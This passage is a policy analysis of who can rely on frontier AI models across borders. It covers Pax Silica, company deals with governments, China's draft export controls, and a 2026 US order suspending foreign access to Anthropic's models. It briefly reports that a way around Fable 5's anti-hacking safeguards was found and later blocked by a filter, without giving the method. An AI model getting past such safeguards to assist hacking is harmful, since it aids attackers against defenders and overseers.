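Neither policy requires anyone to publish a leading model. This matters because competing Chinese models are already free to download. Saif Khan, a former adviser to the US commerce secretary, expected much of the world "at least on the margin" to prefer Chinese open-weight models to American frontier models, according to Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026). He said this in June 2026, during the restrictions on Anthropic, when such a forecast was easy to make.

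### Pax Silica

Pax Silica is an American-led group of governments that cooperate on the supply of minerals, energy, chips and AI infrastructure. The United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel signed its founding declaration in December 2025. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026) counts 25 signatories by August 2026. Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* counts 24 countries plus the European Union and Taiwan. India joined at a ceremony in New Delhi, but Canada and Mexico have not joined.

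In *The Pax Silica Declaration by countries attending the Pax Silica Summit* (2025), as published by the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, signatories state that they "will endeavor to provide access to trusted partners to the full stack". The full reprint in NE Global's *U.S. launches "Pax Silica" initiative to unleash AI potential* shows that the declaration lists frontier foundation models among the technologies on which members should work together. Because the declaration doesn't define a trusted partner, name a model or set a date, the United States could refuse its best model to every other member and still claim that it had endeavoured to provide access.

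The two copies differ only in the word describing the dependencies that members want to reduce, which is "coercive" in NE Global's copy and "excessive" in the Australian government's. A country that runs its whole administration on American models might well be excessively dependent, but few people in Washington would call the relationship coercive.

Members also say they will cooperate on investment security, coordinate against dumping by state-backed producers, and seek to build only information networks free from control by "countries or entities of concern". The last commitment is aimed at Chinese suppliers of cables, telecoms equipment and data centres, and is hard to apply to downloaded model weights. A copy of Kimi K3 running on a Japanese server with no connection to Moonshot is not obviously under Chinese control, so a member could use it without much embarrassment.

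A separate AI Opportunity Statement followed in June 2026. Its 35 signatories commit to pro-growth policies over strict regulation of AI, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). Jacob Helberg, the State Department official in charge of Pax Silica, had earlier said that the United States would "resist the extraterritorial reach of censorship and burdensome regulations", as quoted in New India Abroad's *US pushes Pax Silica in AI era pivot*. If the promise of American AI persuaded a country to drop a planned law, that would be influence over policy. A signature alone doesn't show this, since a government that never meant to regulate gives up nothing by signing.

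The European Commission signed the main Pax Silica declaration for the EU on 25 June 2026, as it reported in *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026). The US government was then still barring foreigners from Anthropic's two newest models. Signing probably required so little of the EU that the dispute gave it no reason to refuse, so the signature is weak evidence that the restrictions did little damage to the alliance. Bean, who supports the initiative, reports the criticism that it is non-binding and unfocused, and concedes that it has had few tangible results. These include a training curriculum with Stanford University and a pilot project to bring AI to ports and customs offices, starting in Panama.

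### Agreements between companies and governments

Companies also make their own arrangements with governments. OpenAI launched OpenAI for Countries in May 2025, in coordination with the US government. It offered to help countries build data centres at home, provide a version of ChatGPT suited to the local language and culture, and help raise a national start-up fund. In return, partner countries would invest in Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre venture. OpenAI had argued two months earlier, in a submission to the White House on the AI Action Plan, for protecting people's freedom to use advanced AI from "autocratic powers" and from layers of laws. OpenAI is probably sincere in this political language, which also helps it sell data centres.

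A data centre located in a country keeps records there and is subject to local courts, but it doesn't by itself give that country's government control of the model. OpenAI still holds the rights to the weights and supplies new versions. American export law applies to the weights and chips wherever they are.

Google sells a version of its cloud that runs Gemini models in the customer's own building without an internet connection. This brings the customer closer to independence because Google can't switch the service off remotely, but the customer still needs Google for repairs, new versions and licence renewal.

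The British government has published memoranda with Anthropic (February 2025), OpenAI (July 2025) and Google DeepMind (December 2025). They are statements of intent about public services, research and security, not contracts to supply a model. They probably help the companies win later contracts, and they give officials a reason to call someone senior when something goes wrong. Such a memorandum would not have overridden the June 2026 directive.

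Microsoft made the most specific promise about continuity. In April 2025 it told European governments that it would go to court against any order to suspend its cloud services in Europe, and that it would write this commitment into its contracts with national governments and the European Commission. It also planned to keep copies of its code in Switzerland for European partners to use if necessary. The contracts give Microsoft a legal duty to resist, a protection most customers lack. But Microsoft would have to obey the order if it lost, and a court could easily have taken longer to rule than the restriction on Anthropic's models lasted.

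The table compares published terms. It includes the Qatar deal, although that deal is for chips, because it is one of the few that give a quantity and a date.

| Text | Price | Where the system runs | Data | Ending | Continued access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exports Program call for proposals | Left to buyer and seller | Varies; applicants must explain who owns and operates it | Applicants must describe privacy and security measures | No terms for the buyer | No guarantee, even of an export licence |
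| Pax Silica Declaration | None | Networks free from control by countries of concern | No specific terms | No terms | Members "will endeavor" to provide it |
| Qatar chip deal, as announced | Tens of billions of dollars | Qatar, largely in American-operated data centres | Controls on physical and remote access; customer checks | Authorisation runs through 2028 | Up to 300,000 chips |
| OpenAI for Countries, as announced | Negotiated; partners also invest in Stargate | The partner country | Kept in the country | No published terms | No guarantee |
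| Microsoft's European commitments | Not covered | Europe | Stored and processed in Europe | Microsoft will contest an order to suspend service | A promise to litigate, with back-up code |

In their published terms, suppliers have been more willing to promise where data will stay than that the model will keep working, possibly because they control where their servers are but not what the Commerce Department decides. Actual contracts may contain better terms, which large customers can usually negotiate.

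### Would the deals have happened anyway?

The administration justifies the exports programme on grounds of security, influence and jobs. William Kimmitt, the trade official who runs it, wants the next generation of infrastructure to rest on "American technology, standards, and values", according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce Begins Inaugural Call for Proposals for American AI Exports* (2026). Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told Asia-Pacific ministers that "American AI is open for business" in *Remarks by Director Kratsios at the APEC Digital and AI Ministerial Meeting* (2025).

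Supporters point to Chinese competition. Alibaba and Huawei sell "AI in a box", which combines Huawei chips, Alibaba cloud services and ready-made models for buyers with little technical skill, according to CNAS's *Recommendations for Promoting American AI Abroad* (2025). A ministry with few engineers may well prefer this package to a better model that comes without servers, security or an application. American companies are mostly specialists, so a programme that gets them to make a joint offer makes some sense.

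The main objection to the programme is that American companies already sell AI all over the world. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) argue in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* that it risks approving deals that industry would pursue anyway. Salesforce, for example, says its technology already supported government work in more than 30 countries when the department chose the company. If one of those governments now buys the official package, the department can report a success even though that government was already a customer before the programme.

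Winter-Levy and Tawil would look for a serious client in a country that both Washington and Beijing are courting, and for a use that is hard to abandon. They would also ask whether the buyer really wants the product and whether the vendor has delivered before. A use that is hard to abandon has high switching costs, so a recipient who read their criteria would have good reason to insist on a backup.

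They admit that the government can't easily achieve all its aims. Deals that need public support are the most likely to have no business case once that support ends. Governments that China also courts are the most inclined to buy a little from each side. In some countries, visible American involvement can count against a deal. But they see a role for Washington where a foreign bank or utility wants assurances that no company can give, or where rules requiring data to be stored in the country block an otherwise promising sale.

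IFP's *America's AI Exports Program* suggests addressing such worries with servers in the buyer's country and "confidential computing", a technique that hides data even from the operator of the machine that processes it. These measures would largely resolve the fear of foreign monitoring but would not reduce the fear of a cutoff, which the US government had increased by June 2026. Brookings' *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models scorches its hopes* says that exporting the full American stack is hard "if you refuse to provide the most advanced models to any foreign nationals".

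To show that the programme changes decisions abroad, the department would have to publish its deals and say, for each one, who else bid and what difference federal support made. It already asks applicants to identify foreign competitors in their target markets. But those answers may be unreliable, because applicants have a better chance of being chosen if they report a serious Chinese rival.

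## What Chinese policy and release rules say

American officials have argued mainly about which foreigners to trust with American models, while Chinese officials have since 2023 presented China as the supplier that shares its models. In October 2026, however, Chinese officials drafted their own export controls.

### From the 2023 initiative to Xi's speech

President Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative on 18 October 2023, at a Beijing summit for countries in China's Belt and Road infrastructure programme. The United States had tightened its controls on AI chips the day before. The initiative declares that all countries have an equal right to develop and use AI, opposes exclusive groups that obstruct others, and criticises "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt supply chains. It also favours open-source AI. The initiative does not oblige China to supply anything, but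 a country that lost access to Chinese models could cite it when objecting to Beijing.

China took the same message to the United Nations, where the General Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution without a vote in July 2024 on helping developing countries acquire AI skills and infrastructure. More than 140 countries sponsored it, but that is weak evidence of Chinese influence because the United States was one of them and few governments would oppose more help for poorer countries.

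When Xi opened the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, he called on countries to "encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing". Some observers concluded that China would keep releasing its best models as open-weight models whatever the risks. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, thinks they read too much into one line. Openness was the first of Xi's four points, but the second was about risk and keeping AI controllable, and he ended with a warning about loss of control. The phrase "open source and openness" also goes back to a 2017 government plan, which predates today's language models.

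Webster concludes that Beijing wants both development and security and has not decided how to balance them. The draft controls that followed three months later fit this view well, because they favour open releases but give officials a way to supervise them.

### What WAICO offers

Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), to be headquartered in Shanghai, in July 2025. He warned that AI could become exclusive to a few countries and companies. Xi promoted the proposed organisation to Asia-Pacific leaders that autumn, and China launched it at the 2026 Shanghai conference.

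China's most definite promise of AI aid before then was for training. In September 2024 the foreign minister, Wang Yi, presented a plan that included ten training programmes for developing countries by the end of 2025. Courses cost very little compared with a data centre. They might still influence later purchases if officials who learned on Chinese tools specified them in tenders at home, but showing this would require purchasing records.

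In October 2026, alongside the draft export controls, the commerce ministry's spokesperson promised "more convenience and support" for technology exports that WAICO members need for joint training, technology sharing and rule-making (谢 and 黄, 2026, *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, Xinhua). The promise did not include money, computing power or a list of technologies.

Membership would make no difference to access for most users, because anyone can already download Kimi K3 or pay to use it over the internet. The promise matters to a government that wants something China would otherwise license case by case, such as its own copy of an unpublished model or the technology for a very large computing cluster. If members get those licences faster than other countries, WAICO will have become a way to reward friendly governments with access. The ministry has not published any criteria that would let outsiders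 check whether members are being favoured.

### Why Chinese companies publish their models

Some of the evidence shows that Beijing permits and encourages open releases, but not that it ordered them. Senior officials praise openness, and the draft controls would treat open releases more leniently than private transfers. The government could also stop companies from publishing models, by law or by less formal means, as Webster points out. It did not stop DeepSeek V4, Z.ai's GLM 5.2 or Kimi K3, so officials presumably judged the risks acceptable.

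Chinese companies' behaviour suggests that nobody has imposed a general rule on releasing models. Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, argued in 2024 that closed models would stay ahead. Baidu then released ERNIE 4.5 as an open model in June 2025, a few months after DeepSeek's open R1 model drew worldwide attention. Its larger successor, ERNIE 5.0, is closed, according to the Chinese magazine article *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (荣, 2026). Trying both approaches is easier to explain as a response to competitors than as compliance with an instruction to publish.

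The shortage of chips gives Chinese developers a good commercial reason to publish their models' weights. American controls make advanced chips hard for Chinese companies to obtain, and a developer that hosts its own model uses computing power for every answer. A start-up that serves millions of foreign users may have too few chips left to train its next model. If it publishes the weights, users and cloud companies abroad can run the model on their own machines. The developer gives up some revenue but still gains users.

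Publishing also helps an unfamiliar company get noticed. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that the advantage of a closed model is temporary and that publishing earns respect and helps attract talent. Webster adds that it can bring investment and "maybe" a path to revenue. Revenue is uncertain because once the weights are public, any cloud company can offer the same model and push its price down. Low prices attract developers, but only some of them will pay the original company for hosting or support.

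If the chip explanation is right, start-ups should publish models more readily than large companies with plenty of computing power. Baidu, which keeps its flagship model closed, fits this pattern. Alibaba fits less well, since it has a cloud business but published a version of its very large Qwen 3.8-Max. However, people who build on Qwen may later rent servers from Alibaba, so publishing the model can also promote its cloud business. Commercial motives seem enough to explain most of these releases, although Xi's praise for one strategy may also have influenced companies choosing between two profitable ones.

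Chinese AI models can benefit the government in two ways. Webster suggests that people who build on Chinese technology may come to view China more favorably, and that cheap, capable models threaten the high prices that American companies rely on. The second effect could harm American companies even without the first.

Concern about domestic political control seems unlikely to end the releases. A dissident who wanted to run a leading model privately could need hardware worth millions of dollars, and would still have to reach people over platforms that verify identities and monitor speech. Webster thinks a cyberattack on Chinese interests is more likely to prompt restrictions. Beijing's willingness to allow open releases may therefore depend less on foreign policy than on how much future models could help attackers damage Chinese networks.

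### The draft catalogue of 16 October 2026

China keeps a list of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. On 16 October 2026 the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to it, of which 23 concern AI, 12 solar power and 5 biomedicine. The commerce ministry's announcement (商务部, 2026) groups the AI items into large models, agents (AI systems that carry out tasks in several steps), computing clusters and information processing. The draft would prohibit exports of 14 of the 40 technologies and require licences for the other 26.

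China would ban exports of technology for automatically generating and altering malicious code. It would also ban exports of large models that companies trained on "core data", the most sensitive category of data under Chinese law, and offered as a service. A third ban would cover high-performance agents built mainly for defence, critical infrastructure or core government work. These bans would probably affect few foreign customers, because they have little prospect of buying such systems anyway.

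The licence requirement reaches the models that other countries actually use. Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026), which quotes the annex item by item, gives three tests for a large model. It would need a licence if it met any one of them:

- training took at least 10²⁶ computational operations
- the model has at least 2 trillion parameters, a term that here means roughly the same as weights
- the model ranks in the world's top ten on mainstream public evaluations at the time of export

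荣 adds that a model trained on "important data", a less sensitive category than core data, would also need a licence. So would advanced agents, the design of AI chips at 14 nanometres or below, the technology behind clusters of more than 10,000 accelerator chips, and AI-assisted methods for finding software vulnerabilities. An agent would count as advanced if, for example, it can break a job into at least 20 linked steps with 80 per cent accuracy and complete 90 per cent of those steps.

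The first test may catch fewer Chinese models than its size suggests. A common rule of thumb estimates training operations as

operations = 6 × *N* × *D*

where *N* is the number of weights the model uses for each token and *D* is the number of tokens in its training data. DeepSeek's R1 has 671 billion weights but uses only about 37 billion of them at a time. With its reported 14.8 trillion tokens of pre-training data, the formula gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a thirtieth of the threshold. Developers short of chips have good reason to build models this way, so the other two tests probably matter more.

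Kimi K3 and Qwen 3.8-Max both exceed 2 trillion parameters, according to Chan (2026), in *China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports*. 荣 also puts ERNIE 5.0 above that threshold. DeepSeek-V4-Pro falls below it, with 1.6 trillion parameters, but ranks in the top ten by the same account. The ministries did not name any models.

The ranking test is hard to justify on safety grounds. A model that can find weaknesses in a power grid's software is just as dangerous after ten better models appear, yet under this test it could become free to export. By then it would no longer give China a lead, so the test looks designed mainly to protect a competitive advantage. The ban on malicious-code technology, which is in the same catalogue, looks like a real safety measure.

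#### Open releases, private copies and APIs

The ministries would not control technology that has already entered the public domain through open-source release or academic papers. 荣 notes that this covers the published weights of Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. A new open release would be an export, but it would qualify for an automatic licence, which the ministry says would work almost as "report and export immediately".

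| What the company does | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Leaves already published weights available | Outside the controls |
| Publishes the weights of a new restricted model | Automatic licence available |
| Offers a restricted model through an API, website or app | Outside the controls on model exports |
| Puts a lightweight version on users' own devices | Outside the controls on model exports |
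| Runs a restricted model on its own cloud abroad | Automatic licence available |
| Installs an unpublished restricted model on a customer's machines abroad | Ordinary licence |
| Exports a model trained on core data | Prohibited |

The ministry exempts APIs because its test is whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. When a clerk in Nairobi queries a model in Beijing, only the question and the answer cross the border, not the model's weights. If a Chinese company installs the same model in a Kenyan government server room, the weights do cross. A Chinese company that serves African customers from its own data centre in Singapore has also moved the weights abroad, but it still controls the machines. That is probably why the ministry considers such cases lower risk and offers them an automatic licence.

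The draft would not affect the copy of Kimi K3 that the health ministry could download today to summarise patient records. Its access to the next Kimi would depend on whether Moonshot chose to publish the model and whether the licence was still automatic. A private copy of ERNIE 5.0 would require Baidu's agreement and a licence from Beijing, but a subscription to the hosted version would require no export licence.

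The easiest arrangement to obtain would therefore be one in which users can be monitored and cut off. A strategist in Beijing might welcome that, but it also happens whenever officials control the movement of technology and ignore the sale of services. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule also treated technology and services differently, and it used the same 10²⁶ threshold.

### Registration and the wait for a final text

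One part of the plan took effect immediately. From 16 October until the revised catalogue enters into force, companies must register before they export a listed technology. The Ministry of Commerce (商务部) applies this to transfers of ownership, licences for use abroad, changes that put a technology's owner under foreign control, and any other case it specifies. Exports that were under way but incomplete also count. The company must report the recipient, destination, intended use and expected value. These requirements suit a sale better than a public download, which has no particular buyer.

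On 22 October, six days after the draft appeared, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster said that DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, had completed registration for open releases and overseas licensing. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) calls this an "approval", but registration is not a licence. The next day, MiniMax made a similar statement to the Hong Kong stock exchange, which covered some of its models, according to Token Runner. MiniMax's statement is better evidence than the social media account alone, because a listed company has legal reasons to be careful about what it tells the exchange.

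Registration evidently did not stop other companies from releasing open models. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reported that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 became available for download within days of the announcement. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro in November. Registration does give officials advance notice of a release and a chance to object before the weights become impossible to recall.

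The catalogue was still a proposal on 2 November, when China Briefing's *China Technology Export Controls* (2026) described its likely effect on foreign companies. The public could comment until 15 November. For the previous revision, the ministry published a draft on 2 January 2025, according to Geopolitechs' *MOFCOM Tightens Export Controls on Gallium Extraction and Battery Cathode Material Technologies*, and adopted the changes more than six months later, on 15 July, through 商务部's *关于调整发布《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》的公告* (2025). If the AI revision took equally long, China would adopt it in late April 2027. The ministries could move faster, but the registration duty gives them less reason to hurry.

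### How the draft differs from the American order

The American order of June 2026 restricted hosted access, cutting foreigners off from two models that Anthropic had kept on its own servers. The Chinese draft covers downloaded and transferred technology but not hosted use. Each government has focused on how its own companies distribute their best models. A control on published weights would have had little effect on Anthropic, which doesn't publish them, while a control on APIs alone would still have let people download Kimi K3.

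Cutting off access to a hosted model, the American method, interrupts users' work at once, whereas refusing a licence for a new open release would hurt them only as their existing copies became outdated. The American method would therefore be more useful to a government that wanted quick concessions. A licence refusal could still hurt a buyer who had planned around a private installation and had no comparable alternative.

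The API exemption means that a company doesn't need an export licence to provide the service, but it doesn't guarantee access either. Chinese authorities had already discussed possible limits on overseas access to the most advanced models, including unreleased ones, with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai in July, according to a Reuters report that AsiaOne cites. These were discussions rather than an order, but they show that officials were considering limits on more than the transfer of weights.

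### Preparation to withhold, or ordinary oversight

Catherine Thorbecke takes a more suspicious view in The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), arguing that Beijing is not shutting off its models but "is making clear that it can". China spent nearly two years getting foreign developers used to cheap open models, and start-ups and research institutions would suffer if the supply stopped. The July talks support this view, as does the special treatment for WAICO members, which would let officials treat countries differently based on their relationship with China. Officials could also easily tighten automatic licensing, because once every new release passes through a government system, they can slow one down without passing another law.

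Chinese officials describe the revision as routine. They have revised the catalogue several times since 2001, and the spokesperson said this revision was not aimed at any country. In Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), Cui Fan, a professor at the University of International Business and Economics in Beijing, says that the United States, the European Union, Japan and others also regularly manage technology exports, though in different ways. Global Times is a state newspaper and would be expected to print this view, but parts of it are easy to verify. The previous revision removed some restrictions and added others. In the full answers published as 央视新闻's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), the ministry also promises to drop technologies from the list as they become outdated.

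A recent case also gave Beijing a reason to tighten its rules at home. Manus, a company that developed an AI agent in China, moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore in the summer of 2025. In December, Meta announced that it would buy the company for $2 billion to $2.5 billion. Chinese ministries began an investigation within two weeks, the government prohibited the purchase in April 2026, and Manus said in August that the deal was over. 荣 treats the case as an important reason for the new controls. The registration rules fit this explanation closely, because two of their three named triggers are a transfer of ownership and a change to foreign control, which would be of little use if the government mainly wanted to withhold chatbots from foreign ministries.

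On the text alone, China more likely wrote the draft for ordinary oversight than to prepare to withhold models, though the draft would make withholding possible. The early registrations support this reading only weakly, because a government that hoped to use the system as leverage later would also want its first cases to go smoothly. A refusal or long delay for an open release would be much more informative, especially if the ministry gave no technical reason or treated WAICO members differently.

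Recipient states can act before settling the question. The draft controls don't cover published weights, and nobody can recall a stored copy, so a ministry that depends on a Chinese open-weight model can protect itself with little effort by downloading it now. Ministries negotiating for a private copy of an unpublished model have more reason to worry, because under either reading their supply would depend on a decision in Beijing.

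## What happened when access was cut off

The US government cut foreigners off from two hosted models for eighteen days in June 2026. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* reports that the research firm Gartner called this the first time a government had blocked a model that customers were already using. Nobody knows yet whether the Chinese government would withhold an open model to pressure another country.

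### From launch to shutdown in three days

On Tuesday 9 June, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went on general sale. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's defensive cybersecurity programme.

At 5:21 on Friday afternoon, Washington time, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. From then on it needed a licence to give any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world. This applied to foreigners in the United States, except permanent residents, and to Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had 90 minutes to comply, according to a person close to it cited in The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models*.

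A host can usually tell roughly where a request comes from, but not the user's nationality. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone, including Americans. Its other models stayed available. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter gave no specific details of the security concern, and the company believed the order was a misunderstanding.

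On 26 June, Lutnick sent a second letter exempting "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff, but only for Mythos 5, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Mythos 5 was the easier model to restore selectively because its users had been vetted, so Anthropic already knew who they were.

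The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Allies' access to Mythos 5 was less certain. On 30 June, only some American organisations had it back, and Anthropic was still discussing access for other partners at home and abroad, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

### A private letter with worldwide reach

Export controls usually apply to every seller of a listed technology. Lutnick used a faster tool, an "is-informed" letter, in which the Commerce Department privately tells one company that it now needs a licence for particular transactions. The department has sent such letters fairly regularly to American sellers of chips and chipmaking equipment, usually about specific buyers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*.

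The letter to Anthropic cited a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. It also cited a regulation on goods that might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. The law firm Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials some factual basis for fearing this. But it found no precedent for applying the regulation to all foreign people and organizations, regardless of country.

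The boldest step was to treat the use of a hosted model as an export. If an engineer in California gives controlled technology to a Chinese colleague, American law can treat this as an export to China, even if the technology never leaves the country. But people who use Fable 5 receive only its answers, not its weights. The Commerce Department had said in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under export control, which suggests that its members thought existing law was inadequate.

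Commerce could reply that access slowly transfers the technology, because users can copy much of a model's ability by distilling it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* compares this to ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which a computer turns into object code that it can run. Giving source code to a foreigner in the United States can count as an export, but giving object code does not, even though an engineer can, with enough effort, work backwards from object code to source code. If that possibility doesn't make object code an export, it is hard to see why distillation should make a chatbot's answers one.

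Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, was more sympathetic to the government. He thought the law might cover dangerous outputs, such as working code for an attack, because they could count as information needed to use other controlled items. He published this the day before Bloomberg printed the letter, which named the two models but no particular kind of output. His theory therefore supports the order the department sent less well than it would have supported a narrower one.

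Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the order. Commerce lifted it a week later, so the company no longer needed a ruling to regain access to the model. Weaknesses in the legal argument for the order offer a foreign ministry limited reassurance, because Anthropic obeyed within hours.

### The government's reasons

The administration acted after Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, reported a way to bypass some of Fable 5's safeguards against use in hacking. One official told Axios' *Scoop* that officials had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. The official said the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, perhaps within a few weeks. Another official told Politico that the controls were a last resort after "begging them for hours to work with us",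 according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

On this account, the order was meant to gain time. It resembles the policy in Commey's model of release that gives chosen defenders access before everyone else. The later exemption for organisations that run American critical infrastructure fits that aim quite well.

Anthropic denied that there was much to defend against. It tested the reported technique and found that several less capable models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could spot the same software weaknesses as Fable 5. If this is right, the order withheld no dangerous capability that foreigners couldn't get from a Chinese supplier. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a great deal to lose, so the results need some outside support. They have a little from people close to the matter, who told the Financial Times that agencies within the Commerce Department had tested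 and approved the model days before its launch.

Tech Policy Press mentions another possible reason, that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos and might try to copy it. That claim rests on a single source. It would help explain the alarm but not the remedy, since asking about nationality would presumably not stop a foreign intelligence service that had already got into a vetted programme.

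Anthropic and the administration were already in court over the Pentagon's decision in February to label the company a supply-chain risk. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, welcomed the June order as proof that his department had been right, but the administration said the order was unrelated to that dispute. The administration had not restricted OpenAI's leading models, although Anthropic and some outside experts said they could do similar things.

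The conditions for lifting the order are probably better evidence than any of these statements. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. It also agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Lutnick kept the right to restore the restrictions. He wrote on X, in vague terms, that the two sides had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests (Bove, 2026).

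Nothing on that list came from a foreign government. Washington used a cutoff to obtain concessions, but from an American company. The episode can show how countries react when they discover they depend on a supplier, but nobody asked them to change a vote or drop a telecoms contract to get a model back, so it can't show whether they would.

### Defenders without the tool

More than 100 cybersecurity experts and company leaders asked the government to withdraw the order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Cybersecurity Execs Urge the Trump Administration to Ease Restrictions* (2026). They argued that it hurt defenders more than attackers, as Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) reported. A criminal who loses Fable 5 can use another model or a false identity, but a hospital's security team has to obey the law and still needs to find and repair weaknesses before someone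 else finds them.

Helen Toner, who directs Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told the Financial Times that export control was "very poorly suited" to the purpose because allies were supposed to be using the model for cyber defence at exactly that time. The European Commission had only recently gained access to Anthropic's latest models.

How much the allies lost depended on which model they used. Mythos 5 had no close substitute among open-weight models, but few organisations anywhere had it. In the British and American tests that Woodward and Rogoyski describe, even Kimi K3, an open-weight model that came out a month later, did not achieve the most severe kind of break-in on any of 41 tasks, while the most capable closed models did so on an average of 20.

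Fable 5 had many more users, but they lost less. Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said that hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost access to it. They had, but the model had been on sale for only three days. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, some businesses had already built it into their work and were stopped mid-task. They could still fall back on Anthropic's older Opus 4.8 or on OpenAI's GPT-5.5. In the invented agency's calculation, the months without a model were close to zero and the substitute was nearly as good as the original. If the same order had come a year after launch, with no older model to return to, users would have lost far more.

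Anthropic acknowledges that the new filter flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, so the model some defenders got back was slightly less useful than before.

### The limit on GPT-5.6

While the order on Anthropic's models was still in effect, two White House offices asked OpenAI to release its next model, GPT-5.6, first to a small set of government-approved partners. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. A source said officials stepped in because the model had "Mythos-like" capability and they wanted to be sure of its safeguards.

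About 20 companies got the model on 26 June, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI complied with the arrangement but objected to it in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026). It said such a process should not become the long-term default because it kept the best tools from users, cyber defenders and "global partners who need them".

The general release came on 9 July, after more government testing. A source in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) called the government's decision a green light, but a White House official rejected that description: "No such permission is required or granted." The official was formally correct, because President Trump's executive order of 2 June set up voluntary testing and ruled out mandatory licences. But a competitor had just lost two models on 90 minutes' notice, which must have made the request harder for OpenAI to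 decline.

The episode weakens the theory that the June order was only meant to punish Anthropic, although OpenAI got weeks of consultation rather than an ultimatum. The two restrictions also differed for foreign customers. A Japanese bank went without GPT-5.6 for thirteen days, but so did most American banks, and none of them had come to rely on it. However, when a restriction is an informal request, foreign customers have no order to challenge in court and no published conditions to read.

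### What other governments said and did

The order became the main subject of the G7 leaders' discussion of AI at a meeting hosted by the French president, Emmanuel Macron. According to an Associated Press report in Newsday (2026), Macron called it a "good thing" that American officials recognised the dangers of frontier models, but criticised a "strictly nationalist" reaction. He said he had forcefully urged Trump not to keep cutting-edge AI for the United States. He also warned that American AI firms might lose value if access could be cut off suddenly, and promised more money for French AI.

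At the same meeting, Macron asked for access and announced a fallback, which was sensible for a country that needs a model now and can't build one for years. Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026) reported that he also explored a way for "trusted partners" to get the models. Lutnick's letter nine days later used the same phrase. This is weak evidence of French influence, because Trump's executive order had already provided for releases to trusted partners, and the organisations that Anthropic readmitted that day were American.

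The European Commission was more restrained, saying it was assessing the consequences for Europeans. It said the models offered significant benefits for cyber defence but also raised serious security concerns. The Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, said, "It is never a good idea to have one option."

| Date in June 2026 | Who | What they did | What kind of evidence it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | European Commission | Proposed a package on chips, cloud services and AI | A plan from before the order |
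| 14 | Canadian prime minister | Warned against relying on a single option | A statement |
| 15 | French AI and Digital Council | Published proposals for greater digital autonomy | Advice to others |
| 17 | French president | Asked for access and promised more funding | A request and a promise |
| 23 | Legion LegalTech | Sued the US government | An action, by a company |
| 25 | European Commission | Signed the Pax Silica declaration | An action, towards Washington |

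The European Commission published its package nine days before the order, so the package can't have been a response, although the order may have won it some votes. Nolan (2026), in *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*, reports that the package aims to triple the EU's data-centre capacity in five to seven years and envisages €422 billion of investment over a decade. The Commission had not confirmed who would pay. Only about a tenth of cloud contracts would carry the strong sovereignty standard, and the rest would stay open to all suppliers.

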